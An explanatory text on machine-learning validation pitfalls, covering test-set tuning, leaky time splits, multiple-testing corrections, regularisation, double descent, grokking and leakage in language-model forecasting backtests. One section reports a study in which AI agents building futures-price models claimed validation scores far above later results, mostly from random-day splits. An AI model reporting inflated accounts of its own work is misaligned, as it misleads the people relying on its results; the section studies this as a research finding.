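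Nested and non-nested cross-validation chose the same algorithm in 71% of cases when the candidates were a random forest, a support vector machine and gradient boosting, compared with 33% for random picks. With 12 candidates, they agreed in 62% of cases, compared with 8% for random picks. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy was usually smaller than the error of the nested estimate. Both methods yield the same final hyperparameters for a given algorithm, so nesting can only change which algorithm is chosen.

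The result depends on the algorithms having few hyperparameters, and none of the 12 had more than three. Cawley and Talbot had earlier compared two versions of a support vector machine on 13 datasets, a simple one with a single width setting for all inputs and a flexible one with a separate width for each input. The flexible version had the lower error in flat cross-validation. But in nested cross-validation, the simple version was significantly better on seven datasets and the flexible one on only one.

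In Wainer and Cawley's study, flat cross-validation ranked gradient boosting first, but nested cross-validation ranked it third, behind two algorithms with one fewer hyperparameter each. Wainer and Cawley therefore recommend flat cross-validation only to people who need a good model for one problem. A researcher who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another still needs nested cross-validation.

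Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested a more serious breach, choosing hyperparameters by their test accuracy. They trained 36,000 neural networks on two image tasks and three language tasks, with eight network designs per task. For each design, they made 30 new splits of the data and tried 30 random hyperparameter settings on each split. They then compared the test accuracy of the setting that did best on the validation set with that of the setting that did best on the test set.

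Selecting models on the test set raised the reported accuracy for all 40 combinations of task and design. The increase was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a language task with fewer than 3,000 examples. The increase was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 combinations.

That comparison understates the harm of the bias. Averaging many runs shrinks the differences between them, which go in both directions, but it can't remove the bias, which always raises the score. The gain also doesn't reflect real skill. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on 2,000 new images, those tuned on the test set did no better than those tuned on the validation set.

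The rankings barely changed when every network was tuned on the test set. Three tasks kept exactly the same order, and on the other two a single pair of nearly equal networks swapped places. All the networks had the same number of tries on the same test cases, so their scores rose by similar amounts. When only one network was tuned on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 moved up the ranking. Fregonara and colleagues cite a similar case from drug research, where Koleiev and colleagues got a model into the top ranks of public leaderboards by deliberately tuning it on the test set.

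This matters in practice because researchers often report scores on the same data they used for tuning. The official test answers for some benchmarks are secret, so the BERT and RoBERTa teams chose their language models on the public development set and reported scores on it too.

Whole fields also reuse the same test sets for many years. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Roth takes the ImageNet drop as evidence that repeated use had inflated the original scores. Fregonara and colleagues say that most of the drop came from small differences between the old and new images. Their explanation fits better, because the models ranked in almost the same order on the new images. If the best models had ranked highest because they overfit the old test set, their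 accuracy should have dropped more than that of the others.

All this evidence comes from randomly split data. It supports choosing between candidates by flat validation when there are thousands of independent rows, there are only a few hyperparameters and every candidate gets an equal search. It does not justify reporting the winning score as the expected error, and it is weak evidence about dated rows, where the number of independent cases can be a small fraction of the number of rows.

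### Choosing with a misleading validation set

A hyperparameter search selects the settings that score best on its validation set. If that set contains a leak, the selected settings may be the ones that best exploit the leak.

In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) describe a case from Everesteer, their employer, which runs a platform where AI agents build models to predict futures prices. Each row of the data describes one futures contract on one day, with its name and date hidden, and the main outcome is how the contract's return over the following 20 days ranks against those of other contracts. In a controlled experiment, agents running on four Claude models received a training file and wrote their own code to build and validate a model. Everesteer then scored the predictions on four later years by their rank correlation with the outcomes,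 and typical scores were around 0.11.

Many agents reported far better results from their own validation. Of 162 usable runs with a reported score, 39 claimed more than 0.2 above what the model later achieved. The main cause was the choice of validation days:

| How the agent chose validation days | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28 | 26 claimed more than 0.2 too much |
| In time order | 115 | Median claim 0.009 below the later score |

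Randomly chosen validation days leaked information because neighbouring days have almost identical inputs and share most of their 20-day outcomes. Hyperparameter search added little bias by itself. Of the agents that validated in time order, 59 also tuned their models on the same validation days, and their claims were at most 0.037 too high, except in three runs with Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the four models. The reports from those runs do not explain the inflated claims.

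Several agents noticed the problem and switched to a split that kept neighbouring days together. On the seven prompts that left agents increasingly free to choose their own methods, agents using Sonnet 5.5 validated on random days in 18 of 35 runs, those using Opus 5.5 in 5, and those using Fable 5.1 in none. When the prompt told the agents to leave a gap between training and validation days, no claim was more than 0.049 too high. Bencsik and colleagues classified each run from the agent's own description and chose their analyses after seeing the results. But the difference between the two groups is far too large for those weaknesses to explain.

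The platform let the agents score models on a "practice" year that came after the training data, with a gap of 41 trading days. This year was misleading despite the time order because the usual patterns reversed in it and returned in the four years that counted. Across 361 models, the practice score had a correlation of −0.62 with the average score in the later rounds. Eight agents reacted to the practice year by inverting their predictions, five of them even though their own validation data had shown that the original model worked. Inverted models lost virtual money in 24 of 25 cases, compared with 16 of 714 for the other models.

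With 20-day outcomes, a year contains only about a dozen separate outcome periods. A hyperparameter search that relies on one year of validation data will choose whichever settings happened to work in those periods, even if the split has no leaks. Averaging over several validation periods, as in the clinic example, makes this less likely.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, report a result that seems to favour random validation. They used the eight industrial datasets that Rubachev and colleagues had collected, kept the test period after all the training data, and changed only how they divided the earlier rows into training and validation sets. Choosing the validation rows at random, instead of using the latest of the earlier rows, improved the test score by an average of 2.17% over eleven methods.

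Cai and Ye used the random rows to choose models and measured the benefit on later data that they hadn't used for training or validation, so their result doesn't justify reporting a score from random rows.

Their experiments point to two causes. First, holding out the latest rows for validation keeps the model from training on the data most like the test period. Moving the training rows closer to the test period, with the validation and test rows unchanged, improved three neural networks by 1.62%. Second, the validation rows are closer in time to the training rows than the test rows are, so the search favours settings suited to less drift than the model will face in the test period. Reducing this mismatch improved the scores by 0.59%.

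Cai and Ye then designed a time-ordered split that trains on the rows right up to the test period and validates on older rows, about as far in time from the training data as the test rows are. This gained 2.18%, nearly the same as the random split. Its results varied much less from run to run, with a standard deviation 17% above that of the original split, compared with 154% above for random validation. Validating on older rows assumes that drift is similar forward and backward in time, and Cai and Ye found that whether this holds depends on the dataset.

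The clinic's procedure avoids most of the delay another way, by refitting the model with the chosen setting on all the rows with known outcomes before the test. This is simple for a linear model or a forest, but harder for a neural network that uses the validation error to decide when to stop training, because the refit leaves no validation rows.

### What the search does to a claim

Suppose a researcher tries 100 settings of a new method and compares the best with an old method at its default settings. The new method's validation score benefits from both tuning and chance. Testing on an untouched period removes the advantage due to chance but not the advantage due to tuning, which might have improved the old method too. The comparison is fair only if both methods are tuned over the same number of settings on the same validation data. Fregonara and colleagues cite a study by Brigato and colleagues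 in which an ordinary image classifier beat several specialised methods once the researchers had tuned its learning rate, weight decay and batch size.

A reader also needs to know how many settings the researcher tried, which is often more than the paper reports. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that many people informally try several ways to fill in missing values or choose inputs without realising that this is tuning. If they keep whichever scores best, the count should include every attempt, even those made before the formal search.

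In finance, Bailey and López de Prado proposed a correction for the number of trials in 2014. The Sharpe ratio of a trading strategy is its average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. Their deflated Sharpe ratio first estimates how high the best of $N$ strategies with no skill would score:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

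Here $V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, $\gamma$ is about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The expression in square brackets approximates the expected maximum of $N$ draws, and for 100 trials it gives 2.53, close to the exact 2.51. The second step calculates the probability that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero, using $SR_0$ as the bar:

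$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR-SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3 SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right).$$

$T$ is the number of returns, $\gamma_3$ measures how lopsided their distribution is, and $\gamma_4$ measures how heavy its tails are. For a normal distribution, $\gamma_3 = 0$ and $\gamma_4 = 3$.

Suppose the best of 100 independent strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, or 0.0945 per day, over 1,000 trading days (about four years). If it were the only strategy tried, the formula would give a 99.9% probability of real skill. But the best of 100 strategies without skill has an expected daily ratio of about 0.080, or 1.27 a year. Using that ratio as the benchmark lowers the probability to 68%.

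The correction depends on an accurate trial count. If a researcher tried 100 strategies but reports only five, the threshold is less than half as high as it should be. If many of the 100 are near copies, they count as fewer independent trials, and using the full count would be too strict. The formula also assumes returns are independent over time, so overlapping or strongly dependent returns make the result look more certain than it is.

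Other fields can use general corrections for multiple tests. Bencsik and colleagues ran 27 statistical tests in their study of trading agents, and 14 had p-values below 0.05. Seven of these remained significant after Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence the more tests a researcher runs. The losses from inverted predictions were still significant, but the 9-point difference in returns between agents running on Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 was not.

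## What regularisation can and cannot show

Regularisation is any constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Authors sometimes cite it as a reason to trust a result, since a constrained model seems less able to memorise chance patterns. The regression on 40 noise inputs and 100 rows tests that reasoning well, because its data contain no real pattern to learn.

### How a penalty reduces optimism

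Ridge regression chooses coefficients $b_j$ that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on their size:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat f_i)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d} b_j^2.$$

Suppose the 40 inputs have unit variance and are exactly uncorrelated across the 100 rows. Moving one coefficient from its least-squares value $\hat b$ to $b$ then raises the squared error by $100(b-\hat b)^2$. The total of this and $\lambda b^2$ is smallest at

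$$b=\frac{100}{100+\lambda}\,\hat b,$$

so a penalty of 100 halves every coefficient and a penalty of 900 leaves a tenth of it.

Least squares absorbed 0.4 of the noise variance and left a training error of 0.6. With the coefficients multiplied by $s$, the training error is $0.6+0.4(1-s)^2$ and the error on new outcomes is $1+0.4s^2$. The gap between them is still twice the average covariance between fitted values and their own outcomes. Statisticians express this covariance as effective degrees of freedom:

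$$\text{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Cov}(y_i,\hat f_i),\qquad \text{optimism}=\frac{2\sigma^2\,\text{df}}{n}.$$

For least squares, df is the number of inputs. If the fitted values move only half as far with their outcomes, df halves too.

| Ridge penalty | Effective degrees of freedom | Training error | Error on new outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
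| 100 | 20 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.40 |
| 900 | 4 | 0.924 | 1.004 | 0.08 |

Real inputs are usually correlated. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019), in *lassopack*, explain that ridge then shrinks the coefficients most in the directions where the inputs vary least. The data determine the coefficients poorly in those directions, which is why least squares did so badly on fresh rows. With 40 Gaussian noise inputs, a penalty of 100 lowers the expected error on fresh rows from 1.68 to about 1.09.

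The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values $|b_j|$ instead of the squares. In the uncorrelated example, a lasso penalty of 20 moves every coefficient 0.1 towards zero and sets those smaller than 0.1 in absolute value to zero. The least-squares coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 13 of the 40 stay nonzero. For the lasso, df is the expected number of nonzero coefficients, so the gap is about 0.25.

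Both penalties depend on the inputs' units, so analysts usually rescale the inputs to equal variance first. They should calculate the scaling from the training rows alone, although Roth found that using all the rows changed the AUC by less than 0.001 on average.

Limiting the depth of a decision tree works in a similar way. A regression tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each leaf. In a leaf with 20 rows, each outcome has a weight of 1/20 in its own prediction, so the leaf's weights add up to 1. If the leaves were fixed in advance, df would equal the number of leaves, at most 8 for depth 3 and 64 for depth 6. A real tree has a higher df because it also uses the outcomes to choose its splits. A tree that grows until each leaf has one row reproduces every training outcome.

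Early stopping ends training before the model fits the data as closely as it can. Suppose the noise regression starts with all coefficients at zero, and each training step closes 10% of the remaining distance to the least-squares solution. After seven steps the coefficients have covered 52% of the distance, which gives the same model as a ridge penalty of about 92.

Analysts usually choose when to stop training by watching the error on validation data. When Roth used the test data instead, the AUC rose by 0.008 on average and increased on 76% of datasets.

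### Why a leaky split picks too weak a penalty

The best penalty for the noise regression is infinitely strong, since the coefficients should all be zero. A clean validation set would show that on average. Now suppose the validation set contains a close neighbour in time of each training row, with the same inputs and noise that has a correlation of $\rho$ with the training row's noise. The expected validation error becomes

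$$1+0.4s^2-0.8\rho s,$$

where the last term is the reward for copying noise that the two rows share. This error is lowest at $s=\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the search picks a penalty of about 11, which leaves 90% of each coefficient. The validation error is 0.68, so the inputs appear to explain about a third of the variance. On independent data the error is 1.32, worse than always predicting zero.

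A leak can distort the choice of tree depth or the number of training steps in the same way if deeper trees or longer training help the model recognise neighbours.

Roth's experiment gives some evidence for this. Roth copied test rows into the training data at several rates and measured how much the AUC rose for six kinds of model. The table gives the average rise divided by its standard deviation across datasets.

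| Model | 10% duplicates | 30% duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (treats inputs as independent within each class) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree without a depth limit | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Models that can memorise single rows gained the most. The tree's AUC gain exceeded logistic regression's by 0.011 with 5% duplicates and by 0.064 with 30%. XGBoost ranked low for such a flexible method, which Roth attributes to its default depth limit of 6 and its ridge-type penalty.

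This support is indirect because the six models differ in more than regularisation, and Roth did not vary the penalty within any of them. The rows were also exact copies, while neighbouring moments are only similar. But the ship data fit the same pattern, since the tree-based models lost far more than the linear ones when the split followed time.

### A regularised model may have learned nothing

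In the noise regression, a penalty of 900 reduces the gap between training error and error on new data to 0.08. The model has only noise to fit, so a small gap is not evidence of real learning.

If the same 40 inputs instead influence the outcome, adding 0.4 to its variance, always predicting zero has an error of 1.40.

| Ridge penalty | Gap in both cases | Error on new outcomes, noise inputs | Error on new outcomes, useful inputs |
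|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 900 | 0.08 | 1.004 | 1.33 |

The gap is the same whether or not the inputs are useful, because it depends only on the penalty, the noise and the number of rows. Without a penalty, a model with useful inputs does no better than predicting zero. A penalty of 100 works best for that model, and a penalty of 900 shrinks away most of the signal along with the noise. To find out whether a model has learned anything, an analyst has to compare its error on held-out data with a baseline.

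A penalty also does little to correct for leakage. Suppose a logistic regression's only input is a leaky column like the one Korkmaz added, the share of each person's measurements labelled "case". Halving its coefficient leaves the predicted risks in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. With several inputs, the penalty may even favour the leaky one, because it predicts the training outcomes well.

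Drift is a different problem, because the training data contain no information about a change that has not happened yet. Suppose each value in a series is 0.6 of the previous one plus a shock, and the fraction later falls to 0.5. Shrinking the coefficient to 0.5 would then be ideal, but validation on data from the earlier period would select a value near 0.6. If the fraction rises to 0.7 instead, any shrinkage makes the forecasts worse.

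### Which inputs the lasso keeps

The lasso sets some coefficients to zero, but the inputs it keeps are not necessarily the ones that matter, as people often assume. In the noise regression, 13 useless inputs survived a moderate penalty. The choice among correlated inputs is also unstable. Ahrens and colleagues note that the lasso typically keeps one input from a correlated group, while ridge gives the whole group similar coefficients. If two columns are nearly identical, changing a few rows can change which one the lasso keeps.

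Otto, Fassò and Maranzano (2024), in *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics*, warn that the ordinary lasso does not reliably select the right inputs when they are correlated, as they often are in data collected over time and space. One remedy is the adaptive lasso, which puts a lighter penalty on inputs that had large coefficients in a first fit. Another is the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and tends to keep or drop correlated inputs together.

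Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann devised, tests the choice of inputs directly. The analyst repeats the selection on many random resamples of the training rows, counts how often each input is chosen, and keeps the inputs whose counts are above a threshold. In Barnard's software, each run selects the inputs of above-median importance, and an input must be selected in at least 70% of runs to be kept. Barnard repeats the whole procedure inside each outer fold of a nested cross-validation.

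The method can still drop useful inputs. If the lasso picks one of two nearly identical inputs at random, each appears in about half the runs and neither reaches 70%, although every run used one of them. Barnard therefore warns that an excluded input may still be informative.

Stability selection can also keep useless inputs, because the resamples come from the same rows and share many of the same chance patterns. If importance is measured by the strength of an input's correlation with the outcome, about six of the 40 noise inputs would pass Barnard's threshold, by a normal approximation. Shah and Samworth's version, which uses pairs of non-overlapping subsamples, comes with an upper limit on the expected number of false selections.

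An input that is selected consistently across resampling runs can still be leaky, and Korkmaz's column would probably appear in every run. Resampling shows whether a choice holds under small changes to the training sample, but later data are needed to show whether it holds in a different period.

### Perfect training scores and random labels

A perfect training score does not prove that a model has memorised its data and learned nothing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The table shows the accuracy of a network with about 1.6 million parameters, compared with 10% for guessing.

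| Training labels | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| True | Weight decay | 100% | 86.03% |
| True | Weight decay and randomly cropped images | 100% | 89.05% |
| Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step, which in the simplest kind of training is the same as a ridge penalty. Without cropping, it added only about 0.3 points here, and the network could still fit random labels perfectly with weight decay on, although another network, AlexNet, could not. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions on new data.

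Later studies have looked for other signs that separate learning from memorising. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 copies of a network from different random starting points. Copies trained on true labels mostly agreed about new images, while those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images but disagreed on new ones, even as they became increasingly confident.

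Such disagreement is a useful warning because an analyst can measure it without labels for the new images. But measuring it still requires unseen inputs, and agreement would not rule out a leak, since every copy could rely on the same leaky input.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the network's internal layers also differ, with a much simpler structure (a lower rank) after training on true labels than on random ones. However, according to *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), the inner layers of networks that memorise shuffled labels keep some ability to generalise, even after the networks' own predictions on new data have got worse.

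### Double descent

The usual advice is to make a model complex enough to capture the pattern but not so complex that it fits the noise. On this view, test error falls and then rises as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that it can fall a second time. The error peaked at about the size where the model first fitted its training data perfectly. Models larger than that did better, often better than the best small one. They saw this double descent in neural networks, random forests and boosting.

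Beyond the peak, many solutions fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues' linear method picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. A larger model allows more solutions, including smoother ones.

Even the noise regression shows double descent. With Gaussian inputs and more inputs ($d$) than rows ($n$), the smallest-norm exact solution has an expected error on fresh rows of $1+n/(d-n-1)$, which falls as $d$ grows.

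| Noise inputs, with 100 rows | Training error, no penalty | Fresh rows, no penalty | Fresh rows, ridge penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 1.68 | about 1.09 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.00 | about 1.16 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.11 | about 1.18 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 | about 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 | about 1.09 |

The error falls from 12.11 to 1.11 even though there is nothing to learn. The coefficients get smaller as the model spreads its fit over more inputs, so the predictions approach zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same limit for linear regression, where a large enough model ends up with the same error as always predicting zero, however strong the signal is. A second descent is therefore evidence of learning only if the error also falls below a baseline.

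A moderate penalty removes the peak, as the last column shows. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that this is why double descent generally does not appear when developers train increasingly large language models. The theory is rigorous for linear regression and similar models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says a complete account "remains elusive".

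A common explanation for why models that fit their training data perfectly can still predict well is that training prefers simple solutions. Classical theorems link the simplicity of a whole class of models to a small gap between training and test error. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) find no such theorem for the simplicity of a single model that fits its data perfectly. The explanation is therefore incomplete, because a fitted network's simplicity does not guarantee good predictions on new data.

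### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. For division modulo 97, where the numbers wrap around after 96, they trained a network on half of the table and tested it on the rest. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the held-out entries barely rose above chance until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

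Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed on one of the tasks. Power and colleagues left it out of the million-step example to emphasise how late the improvement could come.

Later experiments show that the amount matters. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives results for ten runs at each of eight strengths:

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average step |
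|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

The runs with the weakest decay may have ended before the network could generalise. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) finds that the time to generalise is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the weight decay. By this relation, a run with a decay of 0.01 would need more than 100,000 steps to generalise. Very strong decay can prevent the network from fitting even its training data.

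Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the same delay occurs in ridge regression with more coefficients than rows. Some combinations of coefficients do not affect predictions on the training rows, so they keep their random starting values until weight decay shrinks them. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, they shrink by 0.01% per step and take about 23,000 steps to fall to a tenth of their starting size, although the training error can be almost zero within 50 steps. Weaker decay lengthens the delay without limit.

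Grokking may have causes other than weight decay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, studied a model with hundreds of noise inputs and one input that determines the label exactly but has very small values. The model fits the noise quickly and learns the useful input slowly, so it can grok without weight decay. Too much decay can keep it from ever reaching the target accuracy.

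Few practitioners are likely to see such a long delay. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that grokking appears mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the data grow. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) removed it from algorithmic tasks and produced it with images, text and molecules, but Jeffares and van der Schaar note that researchers get it on those kinds of data by starting the network with greatly inflated weights. Xu and colleagues, however, cite several reports of grokking in large language models.

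In Gning and Dohmatob's analysis of grokking, a model with fewer noise inputs than rows can reach high training accuracy and later learn the useful input. With more noise inputs than rows, the model can fit every training label and stay at 50% test accuracy, or chance, however long it trains. Both models can have a perfect training score and the same penalty, so only their accuracy on held-out data distinguishes them.

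A held-out score applies to the model at the training step when the analyst measured it, so a low score after 1,000 steps does not prove that more training would be useless.

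## Language models tested on events before their training cutoff

Developers train a language model on text that ends at some date, its training cutoff. Researchers often test how well the model forecasts by running a backtest, which scores it on past events as if they had not happened yet. For example, they might ask the model to estimate, as of January 2023, the probability that a new country would join NATO that year, and then compare its estimate with what happened.

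Giving the NATO question an early date does not create a temporal split, because the date doesn't change what the model was trained on. The clinic knows that days 801 to 970 were not in its model's training data, because it fitted the model on earlier rows. If a language model's training text runs to January 2025, that text includes two years of news from after the question's date, including reports that Finland joined. The split has to be at the training cutoff, and Finland joined before then.

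Most of these tests use the Brier loss, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast has a loss of 0, and a forecast of 50% always has a loss of 0.25.

### Training text, search results and hindsight

A model can learn the outcome of an event in training without seeing the test question. Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that later events determine the answer to the question and are also described in later text. For example, a model asked whether a country would enter a recession by the end of 2023 may have been trained on articles from 2024 about its recovery. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this parametric leakage, because the information is in the model's parameters rather than its inputs.

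Testing only on events after the cutoff would avoid the problem if developers reported cutoffs exactly, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that they often don't. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it was not aware of any meeting between Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Some developers also base the stated cutoff only on the main training text and ignore material from later stages of training. A model's release date is a safe upper limit on its cutoff. *FinCosmos* (2026) notes that a model's effective knowledge can also end months before the stated date.

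Many forecasting systems also search the web, and researchers usually limit the search to pages from before the question's date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested search engines' date filters on 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, fetching about 100 pages for each. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the question's date, and 41% had at least one page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

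The pages leaked later information in several ways. For a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a tracking page from 2017 that was updated until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a December 2023 launch. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO, which happened in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which revealed the answer to a question about whether they would go to war by 2024.

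El Lahib and colleagues gave the model gpt-oss-120b different sets of pages for 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. Its Brier loss was 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing strong leaks. They chose only questions where at least one page revealed the answer, so the drop would be smaller over a normal mix of questions. The same model judged which pages leaked, and it agreed with human judges on 76% of a sample.

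Even if researchers remove pages that contain later facts, today's search engine still ranks the remaining results, and its ranking can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology prominently. Those pages can be old and accurate, but few people would have picked them out before the pandemic.

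Hindsight can also enter through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster who knows the backtest takes place in 2025 can answer "no" without knowing anything about her health, because only her death could have settled the question by then. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. Researchers can prevent this by keeping only questions that would be settled by the time of the test whatever the outcome.

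Questions written from old news reports have a related flaw, since news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they call the judgement subjective. As a more objective test, they trained a small 2021 language model on the wording of such questions, with no access to news. It picked the right one of four options up to 80% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 55% on those from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another platform, against 50% for guessing.

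### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

To check whether a model learned outcomes during training, researchers commonly compare its scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does better on the earlier events, they suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie ran this check on questions where it should have found no leakage.

The study used 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects questions from prediction markets and other sources. The score for each question was the Brier loss of the human crowd's forecast minus the model's, so a positive score means the model beat the crowd. For each of five leading models, the study compared the earlier and later halves of the questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff.

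GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so an auditor would have reported a leak in each. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. A model's legitimate knowledge is greatest for the period just before its cutoff. That knowledge goes out of date, so the model forecasts later events less accurately. MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period, so its knowledge had little time to age. When the researchers scored all five models on that period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

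They also take this as evidence that the documented cutoffs are right, but the evidence is weak. If GPT-5's training text had run a few months past its stated cutoff of September 2024, the leak would have inflated the gap over its long test period without affecting a comparison limited to 2026.

More data would not make the check work, because scores alone cannot separate leakage from recency. Write $m$ for the model's observed average loss on events before its cutoff, $m_0$ for the loss it would have had with legitimate knowledge only, and $L$ for the reduction due to leakage. Then

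$$m = m_0 - L.$$

Zhang and Stadie assume only that leakage does not raise the loss on average and that events after the cutoff have no leakage. Suppose a model's Brier loss is 0.10 on events before the cutoff and 0.20 on events after it. Its loss on the earlier events without leakage, $m_0$, could also be 0.10, if nothing leaked and the model did better because its knowledge of that period was fresher. Or $m_0$ could be 0.20, and leakage halved the measured loss. Both cases produce the same scores, as does every other value of $m_0$ from 0.10 to 1, the highest possible Brier loss.

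The leakage can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.90. The upper end is unrealistic because it requires a forecaster that is always certain and always wrong. But even if we assume that the model without leakage does no worse than answering 50% every time, the range is still 0 to 0.15. Scoring more questions gives a more precise value of $m$ but does not narrow this range.

For the same reason, equal scores before and after the training cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage. The earlier questions may have been harder, and leakage may have raised the scores on them to match.

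### How partial recall changes the loss

A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly for its score to improve. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull on the forecast. If the honest forecast is $P_0$ and the outcome is $Y$, the leaked forecast is

$$P = (1-w)P_0 + wY,$$

where $w$ runs from 0 for no recall to 1 for complete recall. The remaining error is $(1-w)$ times the honest error, so the loss is $(1-w)^2$ times the honest loss. With $b_0$ for the honest loss, leakage reduces it by

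$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w).$$

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a probability of 0.4, and the event happens. Its squared-error loss would be (0.4 − 1)², or 0.36. If recalling the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the loss falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

| Recall $w$ | Forecast | Brier loss | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|
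| 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

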